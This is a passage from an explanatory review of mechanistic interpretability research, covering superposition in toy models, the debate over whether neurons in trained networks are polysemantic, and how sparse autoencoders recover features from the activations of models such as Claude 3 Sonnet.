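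Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained networks on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, it handled all 100. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The absolute-value model had learned to share neurons among features even when trained with squared error, so the choice of loss alone does not determine whether features share neurons.

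### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network fail. Superposition offers a way to construct one. Suppose feature A is absent but has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other features. Raising each of those features by 0.05 raises the reading of A by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. Without superposition, the reading would stay at 0.

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models with adversarial changes to the input, limited to 10% of the average input's length. The models' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Training models to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the average input's length. The researchers hesitated to say how much this matters in practice, since adversarial examples have good explanations that don't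 involve superposition.

They did suggest that superposition might explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Correlations in the data could lead different networks to arrange their features alike, so that the same features interfere. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested this on small networks trained from different starting weights. It measured how well the overlaps between features agreed across networks, where 1 is perfect agreement. With six features in two dimensions, agreement was 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs and 0.92 when correlations linked all the inputs. The share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as correlations constrained the arrangement. When the networks had as many dimensions as features, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This is good evidence that interference can cause adversarial examples,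 but only in networks designed to have fewer dimensions than features.

### Features that occur together

Most of the experiments assumed that features are independent, which is unrealistic. For example, a picture with fur is more likely than others to contain ears. Elhage and colleagues ran a few tests with features that always or never occurred together. Models put features that never occurred together in opposite directions, where interference does no harm. They put features that always occurred together at right angles if there was room, and side by side otherwise. When there was very little room, they merged them into one feature.

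In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that the original account is incomplete for realistic data because it treats interference as noise to be minimized. They trained models to store which words occur in passages of internet text. The models arranged words by how often they occur together, so that active features reinforced one another.

For example, suppose the directions for "fur" and "ears" each have a squared length of 0.7, and their dot product is 0.3. When both features are active with strength 1, the readout for each is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, so interference supplies the missing 0.3. When only "fur" is active, the readout for "ears" is 0.3 instead of 0, an error that a negative bias can reduce.

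*Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference, which comes from a lack of space, from structural interference, which reflects real relationships in the data. In its example, features for the three moves of a hand game share one subspace, and features for the two outcomes of a coin toss share another. Methods that extract features one at a time return five separate vectors and lose this grouping.

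### Data, task and ground truth

The original experiments also used unlimited data, drawing new examples at every step. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) trained the same toy model on limited datasets. With little data, the model stored individual training examples in superposition instead of features. As the dataset grew, the model shifted to storing features, and its performance on new data temporarily got worse during the transition. A direction in a network could therefore represent a memorized example rather than a general property.

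The toy model is trained to reconstruct every feature, weighted by importance, but a language model is trained to predict the next token. Each layer therefore only has to preserve what later layers use, and they may be able to use a feature without recovering its exact strength. The importance weights roughly approximate how much later layers need each feature. Elhage and colleagues did not know how important or sparse the features in a real network would be, and listed estimating this as an open question.

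The largest difference between the toy model and a trained network is that the toy model's features are known in advance. Researchers can look up each feature's direction in W and check whether it overlaps with others. In a trained network, they know neither the features nor their directions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition itself to carry over, along with the mix of neurons that represent one feature and neurons that represent several. They were much less sure about the geometric shapes and the jumps during training.

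### Superposition and scaling laws

As language models grow, their prediction loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that superposition partly explains this curve. They trained the toy model on features that occur with different frequencies, and controlled how much superposition it developed by adding a term to training that either shrank the feature vectors or pushed their lengths towards 1.

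With little superposition, the model stored only the most frequent features, and its loss came from those it left out. How quickly the loss fell as the width *m* (the number of dimensions) increased depended on how common the rarer features were. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.5, the loss falls as 1/√m, so doubling the width reduces it by 29%. With strong superposition, the model stored every feature, and its loss came from interference between them. The squared overlap between two feature directions is typically about 1/m, and the loss also fell as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, so doubling the width halved it. Among models of the same width, those with more superposition had lower losses.

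Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as the features and the rows of the unembedding matrix as their directions. The average squared overlap between rows was roughly proportional to 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. Data from DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied an α of 0.88 ± 0.06.

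The agreement is suggestive, but it doesn't show that interference causes the loss. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and a matrix with tens of thousands of rows and at most a few thousand dimensions must contain overlaps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer layers also contribute to the loss, and to explain a total close to 1/m, they have to assume that this contribution shrinks with width at a similar rate. They did not measure the layers between the embedding and the unembedding, where tokens can't serve as proxies for the unknown features. Shi and colleagues suggest a more direct test of whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter a model's width or the statistics of its features.

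## Do real networks use superposition?

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, distinguishes the two. Someone who finds that a neuron responds to both cats and cars has observed polysemanticity. To establish superposition, they would also need to know the layer's features, and nobody has a list of those for a trained network.

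### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

One rival explanation is that a layer has room for all its features but stores them in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found signs of this in AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. It compared the neurons with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The principal components described the network's representations more completely and were easier to interpret than the neurons. A layer never has more principal components than dimensions, so this result doesn't require superposition.

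A neuron could also respond to unrelated quantities because it holds a nonlinear code. If its activation were the number 0.352 from the packing scheme described earlier, it would depend on both of the packed quantities, which might be unrelated. The random starting weights could also cause a neuron to respond this way by accident.

Finally, the neuron may have a single meaning that researchers haven't recognized. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post imagines a component that becomes more active both when a gas gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. The two events seem unrelated to anyone who hasn't heard of entropy, which rises in both.

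If features sit at an angle to the neurons, researchers can rotate the axes to line up with them. If a neuron has a meaning they haven't recognized, it needs a better label. Only superposition requires researchers to look for more directions than the layer has dimensions.

### The evidence up to 2023

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1 and responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The explainer *what are polysemantic neurons*, written when most researchers accepted superposition, considers whether such a neuron might detect a shared property such as sleekness. If so, snakes and ferrets should also activate it. The explainer reports that researchers had tested similar neurons this way and found that only cats and cars activated them.

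*Zoom In* also presented a circuit as an example of superposition. One layer of InceptionV1 had a neuron for cars, and in the next layer the car feature seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Not every neuron in the network seemed to mix unrelated features. *Curve Detectors* sorted images by how strongly they activated the curve neurons and found that even weak activations came from edges and angles, which resemble curves. Any unrelated second function would therefore have to be rare.

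In June 2022, in *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues tried to make a language model's neurons easier to interpret by changing the activation function to

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

This function multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's softmax weight, so a large input to one neuron shrinks the outputs of the others in its layer. For four neurons with inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), the output is (3.8, 0, 0, 0). For (2, 2, 0, 0), it is (0.88, 0.88, 0, 0). In these examples, a feature with a neuron to itself keeps 95% of its strength, while one spread over two neurons keeps 44%. This penalizes spreading features across neurons.

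People could quickly form a clear hypothesis about 60% of the neurons in the new models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. But the new models performed as well as ordinary ones only when a layer-normalization step followed the new function. In the example, this step turns the two outputs into (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which have the same length, so the spread-out feature regains the strength it had lost. Elhage and colleagues suspected that superposition was returning in this way, and that some features had become harder to find as others became easier.

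*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model with stricter competition, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. For each of 100 neurons, a language model described the texts that activated the neuron most, then used only that description to sort 20 new examples into active and silent. It was right 86.6% of the time, a relative improvement of 43% over an ordinary model with the same loss. This implies about 61% for the ordinary model, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. So architecture affects how readable neurons are, but these results don't establish why ordinary neurons are hard to read.

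In 2023 Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for features in the Pythia models with sparse probing, which trains a probe to detect a property using only a few neurons. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, they found that many single neurons were polysemantic, but small combinations of them could detect a concept cleanly. Suppose one neuron responds to "social security" and to chess, and another to "social security" and to recipes. Neither neuron can detect the phrase on its own, but their sum is high only when the phrase is present or the text combines chess with recipes. Superposition predicts this pattern, though features at right angles to each other that don't line up with the neurons could also produce it.

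The same year, researchers at OpenAI tried to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and the researchers scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. The explanation accounted for more than half of the variance in activations for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Many researchers took results like this as a reason to stop studying single neurons and train sparse autoencoders instead.

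### What cats and cars have in common

Nick Cammarata worked on *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI labelling project before moving to Goodfire. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence and that most neurons in trained networks have one main job.

On this reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, which a pointed cat face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that V-shaped flames also activate it and rounded shapes inhibit it. These are good tests because "V shape" predicts the results, unlike "cats and cars". They also contradict the older claim that researchers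 had looked for a common theme and ruled it out. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that a revision of 30 October made the claim more modest. The neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

Cammarata also withdraws the superposition circuit from *Zoom In*. If the network stored the car feature in the dog neurons, a later layer would have to recover it. For example, suppose a car activates the poodle, beagle and husky neurons with strength 1 each, while a picture of one dog activates only one of them. A later neuron with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −2 would receive 3 − 2 = 1 for the car and 1 − 2 = −1 for the dog, so it would respond only to the car. Cammarata reports that nothing in InceptionV1 uses the combination. Without that recovery, the dog neurons' response to cars isn't a way of storing cars. Cammarata knows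 of no other published circuit of this kind.

The essay's own explanation for polysemanticity is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns one pattern and then extends to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic. *I Can See Everything*, a newsletter essay on the debate, quotes another case at length, in which a neuron responded to "pr", to web addresses in Base64 (an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits) and to some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" there too.

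Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost no neuron in the last layer of the original network was easy to interpret, but 99–100% of them were in the retrained one. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

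This is the essay's best evidence against superposition, which predicts that a network short of neurons will combine features that rarely occur together, however unrelated they are. However, the evidence relies on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret, and Gorton had reached a different result with the original InceptionV1, using sparse autoencoders to split some of its polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings. Cammarata's main explanation, that faulty architecture had spoiled the late layers, doesn't apply to the early layers Gorton studied. But splitting a neuron doesn't prove that its parts are unrelated, since a V-shape detector might also split into "cat face" and "car front".

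### What the percentages measure

In language models, Cammarata's figures refer to "poles". A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Older models such as GPT-2 use GeLU, which never goes below about −0.17, so in practice their neurons have only a positive pole. Many recent models use gated neurons, which take two dot products with the position's vector, called "gate" and "up", and multiply them after applying a smooth function similar to ReLU to the first:

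activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU turns a gate value of 3 into 2.86. Multiplying that by an "up" value of 2 gives an activation of 5.7, while an "up" value of −2 gives −5.7. The neuron adds its output vector in the first case and subtracts it in the second, so positive and negative activations can serve different functions.

| Result | Model | What the researchers examined | What counted as success |
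|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A short explanation accounts for over half of the variance |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | 500 neurons chosen at random | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Poles, in preliminary audits | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

In Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, about another 7% of poles had two related functions, and Cammarata did not yet understand 2–4%.

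The 1.7% and 70% come from the same model, so the neurons can't explain the difference. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about plus or minus four percentage points. The tools have improved since 2023, when GPT-4 wrote the explanations, but the criterion also became easier to meet. Suppose that, out of 10,000 tokens, a neuron activates at strength 10 on ten mentions of the *Titanic* and at strength 1 on 2,000 unrelated tokens. An explanation that perfectly predicts the activations on the *Titanic* mentions, but none of the others, accounts for only 37% of the variance. The neuron therefore fails the 2023 test, although "the *Titanic*" is clearly its main meaning.

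The 90% figure also comes from a newer, larger model, and it counts poles rather than neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and many of those would still have two different jobs. As *I Can See Everything* points out, 1.7% and 90% are not like-for-like measures of interpretability.

Cammarata acknowledges most of this in a long note. The figure depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. For example, the essay's *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. The labelling tools can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's seemingly unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. In samples that Cammarata examined more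 closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when strongly active, but these samples were small. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on a single score.

### Nanda, Potts and Hilton

Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. Nanda thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

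Almost any list has something in common if one searches long enough, and an AI labeller can search for a very long time. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates this problem with an example meant to support the essay. It describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, which seem unrelated until one learns that they are all made in Italy. A unifying description like this has little value until it correctly predicts the neuron's response to something new, as the V shape did with pool tables.

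Nanda's other concern, Hindustan Times reports, is that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but can't guarantee that they know all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might take part in something dangerous when it is active together with a neuron for socks. This would be a problem even if every neuron had one main job, because the danger would lie in the combination.

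*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports two harsher reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of leading models' inner workings that researchers understand at less than 0.01%, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's point about how much work remains could be true whether or not neurons are polysemantic. Potts's criticism fairly described the claims about language models in October, when Cammarata had published a summary of the audits but not the technical paper the essay promised.

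### The technical paper

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In such a model, each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They then traced what activated each neuron and which later components used its output, and grouped these uses into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For instance, one neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Some neurons, however, were genuinely polysemantic.

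AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model that had read the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** The researchers ablated the neuron and substituted activations predicted from the description. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair.
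- **Writing.** From the description, a language model wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The detection test is fairly easy because it uses random text as the contrast, and even a vague description such as "American geography" would separate mentions of Colorado from most random text. The simulation test is more informative because it requires a prediction for every token. Both results are much stronger evidence than the essay's audits, but they apply mainly to strong activations and don't directly check the 90% estimate, which came from a different model.

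The sparsity result doesn't rule out superposition. Superposition requires that few features are active at once, so a model that uses it could also need only a small share of its neurons on each token. A small share can still be a large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person could not read through 286,000 neurons to explain one prediction, even if every neuron had a clear label.

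The same study raises a possible problem with mixture-of-experts models. In two of them, neurons seemed unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the researchers sorted the tokens with a simple clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The researchers have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. They also plan to test the 90% estimate directly.

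Neurons might look easier to interpret on ordinary text than on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that results like those of Tigges and colleagues depend on the texts researchers use. Elhage and colleagues proposed reverse engineering in 2021 partly to anticipate problems nobody had yet seen, and such problems may arise on inputs missing from standard datasets.

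### Neurons as parts of a circuit

If superposition scattered each feature over many neurons, circuits made of neurons should be much larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, months before Cammarata's essay, and found that circuits made of MLP neurons were as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. One of their tasks was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes the two kinds of circuit for this task as comparably faithful too.

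This removes one practical argument for autoencoders, because neurons come with the model and need no extra training. It is weaker evidence about what individual neurons represent, because the method selects neurons only for their effect on the task at hand. A circuit can contain few neurons even if each one serves other functions in other tasks.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) helps reconcile the old and new results. It compared gated neurons, split by sign, with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a few features at a time. Single neurons were polysemantic over a broad range of activations, but their strongest activations could be as consistent in meaning as those of transcoder features. Keeping only the strongest neurons changed the model's output probabilities less than using a transcoder did, although the transcoder reproduced the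 layer's activations more accurately. Transcoders were also better at detecting very specific patterns, such as particular pairs of words.

All these studies describe neurons at least partly by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write into the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both prompts, it raises the logit of "John". An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect in both contexts.

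In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is hard to reconcile with superposition among neurons, because a neuron always writes along the same line. If it belonged to ten unrelated features, its output should push towards all ten whenever it was active.

Shone and Dunlap also found neurons useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model about as well as trained methods did.

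### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

Even if every neuron had one meaning, the residual stream could still use superposition. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, but its stream has only 1,600 dimensions, which is 192 neurons per dimension. If a tenth of the neurons write distinct features, the stream has to carry about 19 features per dimension, and their directions can't all be at right angles. Layers could erase features that earlier layers wrote, but they would have to erase nearly all of them to avoid superposition.

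The new evidence is therefore mainly about neurons in MLP layers, where Elhage and colleagues had expected a mixture of clean and shared ones anyway. It suggests that more of these neurons are clean than researchers believed, at least when strongly active. Researchers still need tools that find overlapping directions in the residual stream.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

Recursive generalization predicts that a neuron responds to things that the network treats as similar, while superposition predicts that it responds to things that rarely occur together. One test would give an AI labeller a mix of real neurons and decoys, without saying which is which. Each decoy would combine the inputs that activate two unrelated neurons. If the labeller found a convincing common theme for the decoys as often as for the real neurons, the themes would be little evidence of generalization.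 If its descriptions of real neurons predicted new inputs much better than its descriptions of decoys did, that would favour generalization.

Snapshots of the model during training offer another test. If "do it yourself" grew out of "iy" through "diy", the snapshots should show the intermediate step. Under superposition, a neuron could gain a second meaning without a step linking it to the first. Cammarata reports watching the least interpretable neurons of the original InceptionV1 expand to related features, but others would have to repeat this with randomly chosen neurons.

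Retraining a network from different random weights might also help test for superposition. If features are grouped into neurons arbitrarily, cats should share a neuron with cars in one copy and with something else in another. Finding the same groupings in both copies would be less conclusive, because correlations in the data can lead networks with superposition to arrange their features similarly.

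The most direct test for superposition is to reduce the number of neurons. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the best code gives each underlying variable its own neuron if there are enough neurons. If there are too few, the variables spread over many neurons, much as in superposition. The assumptions include that the variables are sparse and that activations are never negative, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to gated neurons, whose activations can be negative. In Cammarata's small versions of InceptionV1, by contrast, one neuron covered many kinds of car.

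The difference may come from the training data. In most of the toy models, the features were independent, so there were no similar features to group. When Elhage and colleagues trained a model with very little capacity on features that always occurred together, it merged them into one, which resembles a general car neuron. To settle the question, researchers would need to train networks of many sizes on a dataset with both related and unrelated features, all known in advance. Unrelated features should start to share neurons as the networks shrink if superposition is right. If Cammarata is right, related features should merge first, and unrelated ones should stay apart even in the smallest networks.

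## Sparse autoencoders: recovering features from activations

If all features had directions at right angles, researchers could find one, subtract it from the activations and look for the next. When directions overlap, subtracting one also removes part of the others, so researchers have to find them together. *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed three remedies:

1. Train models that don't use superposition, for example by penalizing the total activation in a layer.
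2. Train models as usual and find the hidden features afterwards.
3. Combine the two, by training models with less superposition so that the rest is easier to decode.

Elhage and colleagues expected the first remedy to make models worse, because superposition seems to let a network act like a larger one. The second doesn't change the model. For the third, they argued that a small reduction in superposition should barely hurt performance, because training ends at an amount of superposition where slight changes hardly affect the loss.

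Anthropic's researchers tried all three. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain that they gave up on the first because removing superposition did not stop neurons from being polysemantic. They had removed it by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time.

Training a model to predict tokens can favour neurons that respond to more than one feature. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron, and each text has one of four equally common features, which determines the next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2 = 0.69.

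The second remedy is a version of dictionary learning, an older problem of finding a set of directions such that every vector is a sum of just a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which developed the same approach in parallel, explains why this might work. Superposition only benefits a network if few features are active at once, so it should be possible to rebuild each activation vector from just a few of the right directions.

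Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary learning algorithms but chose a weaker method, the sparse autoencoder. They worried that stronger algorithms might recover features that the model can't access. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so the two should be about equally good at reading features.

### Encoder, decoder and penalty

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model. For each activation vector *x*, it does the following:

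1. The encoder computes a strength for every learned feature: f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e).
2. The decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions: x' = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
3. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the loss |x − x'|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on total activation, weighted by λ. The autoencoder usually learns many more features than *x* has dimensions. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

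Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, in the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Suppose also that an autoencoder with zero biases has learned these directions for both its encoder and its decoder. When only B is active, with strength 2, the activation vector is (−1, 1.73).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with (−1, 1.73) | −1 | 2 | −1 |
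| Strength after ReLU | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The decoder returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), which is the original vector apart from rounding. The autoencoder has recovered three features from two numbers.

Reconstruction error alone would not lead training to these directions, because an autoencoder with four features along the axes, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), can also rebuild every vector exactly. It would represent (−1, 1.73) as 1 × (−1, 0) + 1.73 × (0, 1), with a total activation of 2.73, compared with 2 for the true directions. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.273 for the axes and 0.2 for the true directions, so the penalty favours the true directions.

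The method works less well when features occur together. If A and B are both active with strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87). Its dot products with A and B are both 0.5, so the autoencoder recovers half of each feature's true strength.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate feature strengths. For one active feature of strength *s*, the loss (s − f)² + λf is lowest when the estimate f equals s − λ/2. Some later designs penalize the number of active features instead of their total strength, or keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

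### From a direction to a label

Training produces each direction as an unlabeled list of numbers. Researchers label a direction the same way they label neurons, by describing the texts that activate it most and testing how well the description predicts its activations on new text.

They can also intervene by clamping the feature, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value *a*. This changes the model's activation vector to

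x + (a − fᵢ)dᵢ

In the example, clamping A to 5 changes (−1, 1.73) to (4, 1.73). If the label is right, the model's output should change to match it. This is a useful check because the autoencoder is not trained on the model's output.

One feature that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens that activate the feature, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who looked only at neurons would have missed the feature.

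### A one-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet

*Towards Monosemanticity* applied the method to the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and mostly studied one with 4,096 features.

Adam Jermyn rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, scoring samples from across each one's whole activation range rather than only the strongest activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where a score above 8 meant quite interpretable and 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. The difference is large, but it comes from a single rater who was also an author of the paper.

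Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction. An autoencoder with 131,072 features kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn that these percentages may be misleading, because each further gain could require many more features.

Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

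The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. For 24 hours, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with this feature strengthened. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) reports that this version mentioned the bridge in reply to any question.

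Another feature responds to errors in computer code. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to other mistakes, such as division by zero. Clamping it to a high value made the model report an error in correct code, and clamping it to a negative value made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

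Claude 3 Opus did most of the rating for this larger model. On average, it rated 100 random features as clearly more interpretable than 100 random neurons, and people who inspected 50 of each agreed.

The set of features was far from complete. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. Claude could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often the concept appeared in the training data. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require an autoencoder with roughly a billion working features.

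### Features that split, vanish or vary

The features also depend on the size of the autoencoder. In the one-layer model, an autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64 strings. An autoencoder with 4,096 features had three: one mostly for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. One with 16,384 features had many more. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest autoencoder for Claude corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

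Some of these distinctions are real. For example, two consecutive digits usually form a single token, so after a one-digit token in a base64 string, the next token is unlikely to be a digit. The model's predictions reflect this, and the digit feature made the difference visible.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a model has an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small autoencoder finds one summary feature for each cluster. If so, the exact number of features is less important than it seems. But if features keep splitting no matter how large the autoencoder is, the number reflects the autoencoder more than the model. Splitting may also mean that the underlying feature is a curve, as with Goodfire's rhyming words.

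A related problem, feature absorption, follows from the penalty. Suppose a model stores "animal" in the direction (1, 0) and "dog" in the direction (0, 1). Every dog is an animal, so a text about a dog produces the vector (1, 1). With the true directions, the total activation is 2. If the autoencoder learns (0.71, 0.71) for "dog", the total is 1.41, so the penalty is smaller. The "animal" feature then does not activate on dogs, and anyone who uses it to search for texts about animals will miss the ones about dogs.

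To find out whether the same features appear in different models, Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer from different random weights, with its own autoencoder. They matched each feature in the first model with the most similar one in the second. The median correlation between their activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The Arabic feature and its match had a correlation of 0.91, but many other features had no close match. The comparison can't show how much of the variation comes from the autoencoders, because the transformers also differed.

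### Similar scores on random networks

High scores for labels are evidence that an autoencoder has found what a model learned only if the scores are low for a model that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. On the shuffled model, the autoencoder found many features for single tokens and others that the researchers couldn't make sense of.

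The difference is much less clear in larger models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper they revised in January 2026, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions:

- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
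- the same, but with the original embedding and unembedding

As a control, they also gave the trained model new random vectors in place of its token embeddings every time a token appeared.

A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each label to judge whether the correct tokens had been marked in a set of passages. Its scores were often similar for trained and random models, and close to chance for the control. The gap between trained and random models was larger for the smallest models, which fits the earlier result.

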